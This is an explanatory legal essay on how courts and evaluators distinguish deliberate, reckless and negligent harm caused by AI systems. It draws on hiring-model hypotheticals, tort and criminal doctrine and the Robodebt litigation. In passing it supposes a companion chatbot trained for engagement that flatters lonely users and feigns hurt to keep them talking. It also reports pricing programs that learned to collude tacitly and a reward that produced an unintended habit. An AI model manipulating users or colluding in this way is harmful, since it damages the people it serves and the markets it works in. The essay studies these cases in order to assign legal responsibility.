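# How courts, auditors and evaluators tell deliberate from negligent harm by AI systems

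## States of mind in law and how a model comes to do harm

Legal systems grade harm partly by the state of mind of the person who caused it. A driver who aims a car at a pedestrian commits a different wrong from one who hits a pedestrian while glancing at a phone, even if the injuries are the same. State of mind is harder to judge when an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes the harm, because a company can build and sell a system whose harmful behaviour nobody specified and perhaps nobody noticed. A hiring program may turn away older applicants because someone wanted it to, because someone knew it would and released it anyway, because someone was careless, or despite everyone's best efforts. Courts, the auditors who examine such systems for companies and regulators, and the evaluators who test them in laboratories all have to tell these cases apart.

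A case of harm by an AI system raises three separate questions: what the system does, how it came to do it, and what the people responsible knew or wanted. Running the system answers much of the first, and training records can help answer the second. The third concerns people's states of mind, which the law had terms for long before computers existed.

### The ladder in criminal law

The usual American reference point is the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Many state legislatures have borrowed from it. Section 2.02 defines four kinds of mens rea, the state of mind that a crime requires.

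Someone acts with purpose when they consciously aim to bring about the result. They act with knowledge when they are aware that the result is practically certain to follow, whether or not they want it (English lawyers call this oblique intent). They are reckless when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent when they should be aware of such a risk and are not. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved, so an ordinary slip is not criminal negligence. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, a comparative study of criminal law and self-driving cars, point out that recklessness and negligence involve the same risk and differ only in whether the person is aware of it.

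The required mental state attaches to each element of an offence separately, so an offence may require knowledge of one fact but only carelessness about another. Where a statute names no mental state, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness. Proof of a higher state always satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so a prosecutor who needs only recklessness does not have to establish whether the defendant also wanted the harm. A conditional purpose normally still counts as purpose, which matters for anyone who builds a system to misbehave only when it receives a particular input (a backdoor).

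The law can treat a person as knowing a fact even if they refused to check it. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it doesn't exist. Practising lawyers usually describe this doctrine, wilful blindness, in terms of conduct. *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide to criminal liability for generative AI, defines it as deliberately avoiding facts that would make one's conduct unlawful. The Code's version overlaps with this definition but doesn't require an act of avoidance. It also applies only to existing facts, such as the fact that a model marks older people down. Knowledge of a future result still requires practical certainty.

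Most continental European systems have two main categories, intent (dolus) and negligence (culpa), and conscious risk-taking must be classed as one or the other. Giannini and Kwik explain that a person who foresees a possible harm and accepts that possibility has dolus eventualis, a form of intent, while a person who foresees it but unreasonably trusts that it won't happen is consciously negligent. A manager whom an American court would call reckless could fall into either category, depending on an inner attitude that may leave very little evidence.

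### The nearest terms in tort

Tort law, which covers civil claims for injury, uses much the same words but draws the boundaries between them differently. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of judge-made law, counts both purpose and knowledge as "intent". Under its 2010 definition, which appears in Open Casebook's *Liability for Intentionally Inflicted Harm*, a person intends a consequence if they act in order to produce it or act knowing that it is substantially certain. Simons (2006), in *A Restatement (Third) of Intentional Torts?*, notes that the drafters put the two halves in separate subsections so that a court or legislature could adopt just one.

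The textbook case is *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955). A five-year-old boy moved a lawn chair, and a woman sat down where it had been and broke her hip. The trial judge found that the boy had meant no harm. The Supreme Court of Washington sent the case back because the boy would still have committed a battery if he knew with substantial certainty that she was about to sit there.

The substantial-certainty test is harder to apply when the harm is statistical. A manufacturer with a million customers knows that some of them will get hurt. Simons thinks this knowledge alone should not make the manufacturer liable for battery, and the Restatement's comments confine the test to a particular victim or a small class of people in a localized area. A federal judge in Maryland reasoned the same way in 1997 about a cigarette maker, which knew that smoke would reach some non-smokers but not which ones. In New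 Jersey in 2002, however, a worker established substantial certainty against an employer who had disabled a machine's safety device and switched it back on only for inspectors. Software that processes a hundred thousand people is hard to place between these cases. Its maker may be sure that the software will harm someone and still not "intend" the harm in the tort sense.

Recklessness is less clearly defined in tort. Rapp (2008), in *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, classes it as subjective, meaning that it depends on what the defendant actually had in mind, whereas negligence compares the defendant's conduct with a reasonable person's. But the older Restatement's wording also covers a defendant who merely had "reason to know" the alarming facts, and Rapp found courts confused about recklessness's borders with both intent and negligence. Where those borders fall has financial consequences.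 For instance, most liability insurance covers reckless harm but excludes intended harm. Ordinary civil negligence requires only a failure to take reasonable care, not a gross deviation from it.

Strict liability is liability without proof of fault. In an example from LexisNexis' *Understanding the Interplay Between Strict Liability and Products Liability*, a property owner who keeps a dog that has attacked before can be liable for the next attack regardless of any precautions. American courts also apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities and some defective products. In criminal law, the Code allows it mainly for minor offences, and in statutes outside the Code where the legislature plainly meant to impose it.

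### How a model gets its behaviour

All these categories assume that a person acted with some result in mind or disregarded it. The link between what a developer does and what a model does is looser than in most engineering.

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Programmers write the program, but an automatic procedure sets the weights. It takes an example from the training data, measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, adjusts each weight slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a rule called the reward scores them, and the procedure makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The system prompt is a standing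 instruction in ordinary language that accompanies every user's input and doesn't change the weights.

A hiring model may be trained on ten years of a company's decisions. If the recruiters favoured younger people, an early graduation year or a long career predicts rejection, and training pushes the model's weights towards using those clues. An inspector who reads the source code will find arithmetic, but no line that compares an age with a limit. But if the rule is in a filter in the surrounding software, or in a system prompt that tells the model to prefer recent graduates, anyone with access can read it.

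OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually full account of a behaviour that nobody programmed. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Staff later traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The passages of its system prompt that OpenAI published call for playful language and mention no creatures. The habit came from the reward meant to encourage the personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that staff audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to conversations where nobody had selected the personality, and model-written text containing it turned up in later fine-tuning data.

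OpenAI wrote that it had set these rewards "unknowingly", but it was no longer unaware of the problem by the time of GPT-5.5, which had started training before staff found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins at once when they tested the model in Codex, the company's coding tool, and added an instruction to suppress them. If the habit had been harmful, the developer's legal position would have changed by then, even though the model had learned the behaviour in much the same way as earlier ones.

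### Five firms with one model

Suppose five firms fine-tune the same freely available model on the same pooled archive of past hiring decisions, with the same code and settings. The resulting weights are exactly identical. Every copy rejects qualified applicants over fifty far more often than equally qualified younger ones.

- Ash wants a younger workforce. Its managers chose the archive because a pilot run had shown that it would screen older people out.
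- Birch wants a cheap filter and has no view about age. Its own test before launch showed the pattern clearly, and it shipped the model.
- Cedar received a warning. An engineer wrote to a manager that the archive contained few older hires and that the model might mark such people down. The manager decided that a test would delay the launch.
- Dogwood never thought of testing for age.
- Elm tested carefully, with a method that specialists considered sound at the time, and the test missed the pattern.

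Ash acted with purpose and Birch with knowledge. A tort court might still hesitate over Birch because it could not have named any applicant who would lose out. Employment law instead separates intentional discrimination (disparate treatment) from neutral practices with unjustified unequal effects (disparate impact).

Cedar's position depends on one manager's state of mind. If the manager understood the warning and went ahead anyway, the manager was reckless. If the manager was fairly sure that the engineer was right and skipped the test to avoid finding out, the manager was wilfully blind, which counts as knowledge. If the manager never opened the message, Cedar may be no worse than Dogwood, unless a court attributes the engineer's knowledge to the company.

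Dogwood was negligent if a reasonable firm would have tested, and criminally negligent only if the omission was gross. Elm was not at fault, so it can be liable only under a rule that does not require fault. But a plaintiff's lawyer would argue that Elm's test was not careful enough, because Birch's result proves that somebody could find the pattern.

A laboratory given the five sets of weights could not determine from them which set came from Ash. The weights are identical, so any fixed test must return the same answer for all five. A randomized test does not help either, because any result R is equally probable for Ash's copy and Elm's: P(R | Ash) = P(R | Elm). By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two are then the same after the test as before it. Full access to weights and internal activations (white-box access) is therefore no better than access to inputs and outputs alone (black-box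 access), and future advances in reading weights will not change that. Even the logs of the five training runs match. The differences are in Ash's pilot report, Birch's test results and their date, Cedar's email, the test that Dogwood never ran and the test that Elm ran.

The argument is limited because its example stipulates identical weights. Real firms with different aims will often produce different models, and some behaviour, such as a drastic response to one nonsense phrase, is harder to attribute to ordinary training data. Weights can therefore be evidence that somebody planted a behaviour, but they do not show whether the firm that sold the model knew about it.

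### Whose state of mind

Each firm in the example behaves as if it had a single mind. In real cases, the relevant knowledge and wishes are spread across several parties, and one harm can involve different states of mind at once.

- The company. The Code's definition of "person" includes a corporation where relevant. How a court decides what a corporation knew is a large question of its own.
- A single employee. Ash's pilot run might have been the private project of one manager who hid it from everyone else.
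- The deployer. Just Security's guide separates the creators of a model from operators, who also offer their own model to the public, and from integrators, who build somebody else's model into their service. An employer that licenses Birch's model may know nothing of Birch's test, or may learn the same thing from its own rejection figures.
- An outsider. Someone who slipped doctored records into the shared archive (data poisoning) would have acted with purpose, while the firms that used the archive might be anything from careless to blameless.
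- The model itself. The Code defines an act as a bodily movement, which fits a model badly, and Just Security's guide leaves the criminal liability of AI as a question for the future. Whether a model can know anything in the relevant sense is partly an empirical matter.

The outcome can depend heavily on whom prosecutors charge. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show. Indiana prosecutors did charge Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, on the theory that executives knew of the defect, but the jury acquitted the company. Just Security's guide contrasts these cases with *People v. Knoller*, in which the owner of two large dogs ignored repeated warnings and about thirty incidents before the dogs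 killed a neighbour. The guide infers that criminal liability would become likely only if a developer received repeated, credible warnings of specific and serious harm and still refused feasible safeguards, a standard that Cedar's one email falls well short of.

When many people contribute to a system and nobody can predict it fully, there may be no culpable person to find. Giannini and Kwik call these situations "negligence failures", in which the usual elements of negligence (awareness, foreseeability and risk-taking) do not identify anyone who is liable. Civil courts face a similar problem. Mark Geistfeld reported in The ALI Adviser in June 2026 that, because AI decisions are opaque, many tort scholars expect negligence or a product defect to be ordinarily infeasible to prove. The example of the five firms suggests that this is too pessimistic about half of the proof, since a plaintiff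 can establish that Dogwood ran no test without interpreting the model's weights. Opacity makes it harder to show what a reasonable test would have revealed.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, closes one way of exploiting the gap. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. The section removes one defence but does not establish a state of mind, so Elm could still make its best argument.

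### How sure a court must be

The same evidence about Cedar's manager can be enough to prove a claim in one court but not in another. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing a man to a mental hospital, the U.S. Supreme Court described three standards of proof as ways of dividing the risk of a wrong verdict between the parties.

Ordinary civil suits over money require a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not, so the two sides share the risk of error about equally. Criminal trials require proof beyond reasonable doubt, so society bears almost all of that risk. Clear and convincing evidence is a standard between the two. Some jurisdictions require it in civil claims of fraud or similar near-criminal wrongdoing, where the defendant's reputation is at stake. The US Supreme Court has required it for deportation, loss of citizenship and, in *Addington*, indefinite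 commitment.

Clear and convincing evidence is also the common standard for punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. Researchers for the Connecticut General Assembly (2003) found that most states required it, typically for intentional acts or reckless indifference to the rights of others. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Punitive Damages in Medical Malpractice Actions*, Alabama requires clear and convincing evidence of conscious or deliberate wrongdoing. A plaintiff seeking punitive damages in such a state has to prove a worse state of mind, and to a higher standard, than one seeking only compensation.

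If jurors think it 70% likely that Cedar's manager read and understood the warning, they should find recklessness on the preponderance standard. Courts attach no official percentage to the other two standards, but 70% would probably not support punitive damages where the evidence must be clear and convincing, and it could not support a conviction. A negligence claim might succeed without settling the point, because a firm that received the warning should have run the test whether or not the manager read it. The Court admitted that nobody knew how far jurors apply these distinctions. It had no directly relevant studies and guessed that people understand the clear and convincing standard least.

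In *Addington*, the justices declined to require proof beyond reasonable doubt for civil commitment. They reasoned that this standard suits specific, knowable facts, such as whether the accused did the act, while a psychiatric diagnosis rests on expert interpretation and is seldom certain. An expert's claim about what a model "knew", drawn from patterns in its internal activations, is much closer to a diagnosis than to a knowable fact such as whether a manager opened an email, so it may be similarly hard to prove.

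## When a company intends what its model does

If Cedar's manager read the engineer's warning and launched anyway, the manager was reckless. Whether Cedar was also reckless depends on rules of attribution, which determine whose knowledge and aims count as the company's. Legal systems need these rules because a company has no mind to examine. The rules vary so much that the same email might prove Cedar's knowledge in a Boston court but not in a London one.

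### Whose mind counts

American federal criminal law has the rule most favorable to prosecutors. Under respondeat superior, a company is responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule to crimes in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). The employee must normally have acted at least partly for the company's benefit, but need not be senior. If one of Ash's managers ran the pilot and hid it from everyone else, Ash could still have acted with purpose, provided that the manager was acting within the scope of the job and at least partly for Ash's benefit.

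English criminal law traditionally required much more. Under its identification doctrine, a company had a guilty state of mind only if someone who counted as its "directing mind and will" did, which in practice meant directors and a few top executives. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords decided that a supermarket's branch manager was too junior to count, so his failure to check a price display was not Tesco's own. The doctrine favours large firms because their directors are less likely to see engineers' emails. Parliament loosened it for fraud, bribery and other economic crimes in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, and the government introduced a bill in 2025 to do the same for crimes generally. Under the Act, a company commits the offence if a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is someone with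 a significant role in running a substantial part of the business. Cedar's manager might qualify, but the engineer would not.

Both rules still require one person to have the whole guilty state of mind. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank was legally required to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 and didn't. A federal appeals court allowed the jury to add together what different employees knew, an approach called the collective knowledge doctrine. The court reasoned that companies divide knowledge into compartments and that the total is what the company knows.

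*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), a proposal for tracing blame through AI systems, describes the doctrine as combining employees' purposes as well as their knowledge. That description is too broad, because the passage the paper quotes from the judgment covers only knowledge, and in 2010 another federal appeals court refused to piece together even the knowledge needed for a fraud-type claim from what innocent people separately knew.

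AI development often splits knowledge among employees in this way. One Cedar engineer knows that the archive contains few older hires, a colleague knows that the model will copy the archive's patterns, and a salesperson knows that clients reject low scorers automatically. Together they know enough to work out that older applicants will lose jobs. But if nobody combined these facts, it is doubtful that Cedar knew this would happen, and nobody there was trying to cause it.

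### Reading intention from the system

In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, the Australian law professor Elise Bant (2025) proposes a way to establish a company's state of mind without finding a guilty person. Companies act through systems of conduct, meaning policies, everyday practices and software as well as people following instructions. Under Bant's theory, "systems intentionality", a company's state of mind exists in these systems, and a court can read it there. On this theory, a company intends to run any system it has adopted. It also knows the features the system needs in order to work, since otherwise the system's success would be a coincidence. A court judges separately whether the company intends a particular result, based on the system's design, including the steps left out and the company's reaction to what happens.

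Bant illustrates this with a cook. Somebody who follows a cake recipe intends to bake a cake, and we can tell that without reading their mind. The cook's intention stays the same if a machine beats the eggs or a helper secretly hopes the cake will fail. If the cook claims to be making a cake but produces pancakes, the obvious reading is that the recipe was for pancakes, and the cook has to prove it was a mistake. A broken food processor might be a good enough excuse once, but not if the cook keeps producing pancakes and never changes the recipe.

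The theory had its first major success in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), which the regulator won in the High Court of Australia. A college offered vocational courses that the government paid for through student loans. It removed safeguards from its enrolment process that guarded against a known risk that unsuitable people, or people who didn't realize they were signing up, would still be enrolled when the fees fell due. According to the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery's *High Court on unconscionable conduct*, the college claimed and kept about A$54 million for such students.

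Bant reports that Justices Gordon and Edelman each used this kind of reasoning to find that the college had acted knowingly and intentionally, without having to attribute a responsible individual's state of mind to it. Two more judges arguably agreed with Gordon. Bant accepts that the endorsement was partial, since the court only had to decide a case about unconscionable business conduct. Edelman also described the test more narrowly than Bant would, limiting it to systems built with the authority of the senior people in control. Bant objects that this would let a company disown a long-standing bad practice because its executives never noticed it.

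The college intended to run enrolment without the safeguards. Another law firm's summary, Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*, concludes that it didn't matter whether the college also intended the risk to come true. In criminal law terms, the judgment is therefore compatible with a mental state short of purpose to cause the harm.

The recipe analogy fits a trained model less well. The hiring model works as a cheap filter whether or not it marks older people down, so the firm need not have known about the age penalty for the system to work. Bant argues that an automated system's default settings and overall design reveal the company's choices. This argument is more convincing for the parts that people chose, such as the cut-off score, the monitoring of rejection rates and the handling of complaints, than for weights that nobody set by hand.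 Dogwood's managers don't resemble the cook with the pancakes on the day of launch, but they begin to if they watch the rejection rate for over-fifties for a year and leave the model running.

Bant acknowledges that reading an intention into a system is different from discovering that somebody had one. Courts infer a human defendant's state of mind, but a company has no natural mind, so they interpret its conduct instead. Since the company has to prove any mistake, a careless firm with poor records could end up in the same category as Ash.

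### What the programmer knew

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what a company knew when its software made trades that no person was watching. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange using a program designed by Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors. Boonen had given the program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, for when market data ran short. On 19 April 2017, a fault on Quoine's side left the market with too few orders. The exchange's software then forced other customers to buy ether from B2C2 at about that price, roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

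Quoine relied on the law of mistake, under which a contract can fail if one side is fundamentally mistaken about its terms and the other side knows it. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened. The majority held that, because the program was deterministic, the court should look instead at the knowledge of its programmer, Boonen. They asked whether he had written the program knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken person would accept such an offer, and whether he meant to profit from that. They found that he had not, and B2C2 kept its contract claim. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

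Whether a system is deterministic is a poor guide to whether this rule applies to it. A trained model also returns the same answer to the same input every time, once its weights are fixed and if its output involves no random choice. The rule worked in *Quoine* because Boonen had chosen the number 10 and could explain why, but nobody chose the age penalty in the hiring model. If a court asked what the engineers knew when they wrote the training code, the answer for all five firms would be that they knew nothing about older applicants, and Ash would escape along with Elm.

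So a court can't apply the rule literally to a trained model, but it can still apply the reason for it. Boonen's knowledge mattered because he decided how the program would behave. With a trained model, that role is divided among the people who choose the data and the reward, test the result and decide to release it. The *Quoine* majority already allowed for knowledge acquired after the program was written, up to the moment of the contract. A court that looked at all of these people over the same period would find Ash's choice of archive and Birch's test result. It would correctly find no knowledge at Dogwood or Elm. Lord Mance's approach avoids the search for past knowledge, but it depends on what a reasonable person would have concluded, so it can't show what anybody actually intended.

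### The objective function as evidence of purpose

Training leaves one written statement of a goal, the objective function. This is the formula whose value training is designed to raise or lower, such as the reward in reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and Chang argue in four steps that the objective function can reveal the intent of the people behind a system.

1. Courts already infer intent from outward evidence of purpose, without direct access to anybody's mind.
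2. An AI system's goals are recorded in objects that a court can inspect, namely its objective function, its reward and the data used for fine-tuning.
3. People selected those objects, so the system's goal is the equivalent of a company policy.
4. What the system was built to pursue is therefore evidence of what those people intended, and the closer the goal is to the harm, the more blameworthy they are.

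The first step is sound, with a qualification. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay defend a strong version of it, in which legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility rather than a description of anyone's mental state. They cite *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man who said he had sold his farm as a joke had to honour the contract. But contract law is designed to judge words by how they appeared to the other side. Their criminal example, *Morissette v. United States* (1952), fits less well. Morissette had taken spent bomb casings from a military range, and the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the jury had not been allowed to consider whether he honestly believed they were abandoned. The evidence of his intent was outward, but the case still depended on what he believed.

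The second and third steps are difficult because the behaviour a model learns can differ from the goal people write. OpenAI's staff chose a reward for a playful personality, and the model learned to mention goblins. A court could have learned from that reward what the staff wanted, but not that the model would mention goblins. The purposes of the engineer who picks a reward also may not count as the company's, at least under the older English rule.

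The fourth step works when the harm is part of the goal. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a model rewarded for getting round copyright protection, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for such a reward. They compare it to *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which the Supreme Court made a distributor of file-sharing software liable if it had acted with the object of promoting infringement. Most harmful models have more ordinary objectives. All five hiring firms trained their model to reproduce past decisions, and that objective doesn't mention age. Mukherjee and Chang's approach would allow the archive to be treated as an implicit goal, but that doesn't help, because every firm used the same archive. Ash differs in its reason for choosing the archive, which is not in the data.

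### A chatbot trained to hold attention

Intent is harder to judge when a company's goal is harmless in itself but predictably leads to harm. Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot with a reward equal to the number of minutes a user keeps talking. The model learns to flatter people and to sound hurt when they try to leave. Some lonely users withdraw from their families and become ill. The company wants long conversations but would prefer that nobody fell ill.

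The company therefore doesn't act with the purpose of making users ill. It wouldn't consider the project a failure if every user stayed healthy.

Whether the company knows it will cause harm is a harder question. If ten million people use the chatbot and each has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of serious harm, the company should expect about 100 victims. The probability of no victims is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000,000, or about e^−100, which is effectively zero. Managers who have these figures are practically certain that somebody will be harmed, though they don't expect any given user to be. As with the cigarette maker in Maryland, an American tort court might well decide that being certain a few unidentified users will be harmed is not intent.

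That leaves recklessness and negligence. Mukherjee and Chang likewise suggest that a goal of maximizing engagement "at all costs", where harm is foreseeable, might point towards one or the other. But the difference between the two depends on whether anybody was aware of the risk, which the reward formula doesn't show. A team that had read a dozen reports of sick users could write exactly the same formula as a team that had never imagined a user getting sick.

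An objective function is better evidence of a company's intent if the company has changed it. Suppose the reward is *r* = *m* − *λh*, where *m* is minutes of conversation, *h* is a measure of signs of distress and *λ* is the weight given to avoiding them. If engineers built the measure *h*, saw it rise during a trial and then set *λ* to zero because the penalty shortened conversations too much, the company knew about the risk and chose to take it. A small positive *λ* also proves awareness, though it may equally be evidence of a reasonable compromise. This kind of evidence counts most against companies that measured distress, because those that never did have no such record.

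Mukherjee and Chang's second proposal for such firms is to treat a system's own predictions as evidence of what its developer should have foreseen. This is persuasive if the system logged a warning about a particular user. But they extend it to the "embedded knowledge" in a model's training data, which is too broad. A language model trained on much of the internet has processed accounts of nearly every known danger, so its developer would have constructive knowledge of nearly all of them. In any case, constructive knowledge is only what someone ought to have known, so it points to negligence rather than intent.

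### The black-box objection

In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), the American lawyer Yavar Bathaee argued that tests of intent fail altogether for AI systems whose reasoning is opaque. These tests require a court to find out what an actor was trying to do and why, which it can do for a person by looking at motives, messages and explanations. Even the makers of a neural network may be unable to tell why it acted as it did, and they may have given it only a broad goal such as profit. A trading program might then learn to place and cancel orders in a pattern that misleads other traders, though no one told it to or expected it to. A court applying a law that requires intent to manipulate the market would find no such intent in the programmers, and it has no accepted way of finding intent in the program.

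Gervais and Nay reply that the law has never needed to see inside a mind and already attributes intent to companies, which don't have one. In electronic contracting, for instance, the law treats the decision to deploy a system for making deals as intent to be bound by them. This answers Bathaee on contracts but is weaker for crimes, because deciding to let a program trade is not the same as deciding to deceive.

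Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, concede that developers may lack the required mental state when harm comes from a chain of actions that nobody specified. They point out, however, that developers choose how much memory, planning and access to tools a system has, and so how purposefully it can behave. They propose rating a system from 0 to 4 on features such as foresight and persistence, though nobody has yet validated the scale. A high score would be a good reason for closer supervision, and a developer who ignored it might be reckless. But the score wouldn't show that the developer wanted or expected the particular harm.

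The best reply, narrower than either of these, is that Bathaee's argument combines two situations that a court can often separate. In the first, somebody at the company knew of the harm or wanted it, and the model's opacity doesn't matter because the evidence of intent comes from the people, as it does for Ash and Birch. In the second, nobody did. Mukherjee and Chang cite experiments by Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or being told to collude. If a shopkeeper buys such a program in good faith, there is no hidden human intent for better technology to uncover, and a court applying a test of intent would correctly find that nobody intended the harm. Whether the law should require intent in such cases is a question of policy.

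### Declining to test

When a model is opaque, a company has a reason not to investigate what it does. The doctrine of wilful blindness exists to remove the advantage of such ignorance. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the doctrine's usual modern form in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), which requires that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate action to avoid learning of it. The court distinguished this from recklessness and negligence.

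In *Global-Tech*, a Hong Kong manufacturer copied a rival's deep fryer from one it had bought abroad, which carried no American patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check for patent problems without mentioning that it had copied the design. The court held that a jury could find wilful blindness on these facts. An AI company does much the same thing if it commissions an independent audit of its hiring model but withholds the applicants' ages so that the auditor can't compare results by age.

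Failing to test is harder to classify. Dogwood isn't wilfully blind, because it never suspected anything. Cedar's engineer did warn the manager, but only that the model *might* mark older people down. To prove wilful blindness rather than recklessness, a plaintiff would want evidence that the manager thought the engineer was probably right and did more than fail to test, such as cancelling a scheduled test or telling staff to stop recording ages.

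Timing also matters because wilful blindness applies only to existing facts. Before training, there is no fact about how the model treats older people, only a forecast. Once the weights are fixed, the pattern exists and a test would reveal it, so a company that refuses to test the finished model can be treated as knowing about the pattern. If the company had refused to study the archive before training, it would at most have been wilfully blind to what the archive contained.

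Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to put numbers on this. Perrier treats a company's knowledge of a fact as its capacity to establish it, and scores each available method of finding out:

*s* = (1 − *ε*) / (1 + *T*/*τ*)

Here *T* is the expected cost of the method, *τ* is a reference cost that depends on the context and *ε* is the method's total error rate. The company's score is the highest score among its methods, and the company counts as knowing the result if that score passes a threshold suited to the legal setting. Suppose the reference cost is ten hours of work. A one-hour test with a 10% error rate scores 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. If the only method took 1,000 hours and had the same error rate, the score would be 0.9/101, or less than 0.01. With a threshold of 0.8, a company with the one-hour test counts as knowing the result even if it hasn't run the test.

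The score is a sensible check on an excuse. A manager who claims to have skipped a one-hour test to avoid delay is hard to believe, and Perrier suggests that avoiding an easy query or a standard validation check could support a finding of wilful blindness. But Dogwood and Cedar would get the same score because they had the same test available, even though only Cedar's manager had a warning. The formula measures how easily a firm could have known, but it leaves out whether anyone suspected a problem, which is necessary for a missed test to show a culpable state of mind.

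### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a rare case in which the public can trace what officials knew about a harmful automated system over several years. The system used simple arithmetic, so it was never very hard to work out what it did or why, but the argument over what officials knew took far longer.

The scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 and looked for people who had been overpaid social security. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period and compared the result with the fortnightly earnings they had reported. Somebody might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earn nothing and claim benefits for the other half. Averaging credits them with A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which they truthfully reported zero, so they appear to owe money. Anyone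 who couldn't explain the discrepancy received a debt notice.

The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging alone. It had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to the summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2021).

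Recipients began a class action in November 2019, and Justice Murphy approved a settlement on 11 June 2021. The government agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, without admitting liability. Under a separate programme, it was also cancelling the debts and refunding what it had collected, and it had returned A$707.9 million by the time of the settlement. The strongest claim was for unjust enrichment, meaning that the government held money it had no right to. Such a claim doesn't depend on what officials knew. Most of the money had been returned, so the remaining dispute was largely about interest.

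The applicants had also sued for negligence and sought extra damages on the basis that the government knew it was acting unlawfully. Murphy thought the negligence claims were weak because he doubted that the government owed the recipients a duty of care. He wrote in the full judgment that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but that proving they "actually knew" the scheme was unlawful was "quite another thing". He saw little evidence that they knew, and cited the saying that one should usually choose a stuff-up over a conspiracy as the explanation.

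The government set up a royal commission in August 2022. By the time it reported on 7 July 2023, the commission had made thousands of documents public, many of which the applicants had never seen. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) recounts the main events. In late 2014, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, a briefing to ministers stated that the law would have to change, and Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed it. By 3 March, the proposal being drafted for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed. It didn't mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

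The commission found that Morrison had chosen not to ask why the advice had reversed, and had allowed Cabinet to be misled as a result. Under the *Global-Tech* test, this would be wilful blindness only if he had thought the scheme was probably unlawful and had avoided asking for that reason. The commission also concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by early 2017, but the scheme continued for more than two and a half years after that.

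In September 2024 two members of the class applied to appeal against the 2021 settlement so that they could bring a new claim for misfeasance in public office. Justice Beach set out the four elements of this tort when approving the replacement settlement. The officer must have acted beyond their powers, must have done so while purporting to perform public duties, and must have caused the plaintiff damage. The fourth element is the officer's state of mind. The officer must have known that the act was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and must also have intended the harm, known that it was likely, or been consciously and recklessly indifferent to the risk. An official who sincerely believed that averaging was lawful would not be liable, even if the belief was careless.

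The claim named five office-holders, including the head and the chief lawyer of the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme. Beach thought a trial would have been largely about what could be inferred about the minds of individual officials. But once a claimant had proved misfeasance by an official, he thought making the Commonwealth liable would have been "smooth sailing", either because employers are liable for torts that employees commit in the course of their work or because ministers had authorized and adopted what the officials did. He considered the case stronger for the period from 2017, when the problems were well known.

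The parties agreed to a new settlement in July 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The Commonwealth will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the original A$112 million.

| Part of the 2026 settlement | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Compensation fund | A$475 million |
| Administration | A$60 million |
| Legal costs | A$13.5 million |

The fund also covers a A$35 million commission for the company that financed the litigation. Evidence of what officials knew explains only part of the increase, since the new settlement also covers people who suffered psychiatric illness after a Robodebt contributed to the death of a relative or partner. But the algorithm and the debt calculations had not changed since 2021, and the new evidence was about what officials knew. Because the case settled, no court has found that any of the five officials committed misfeasance.

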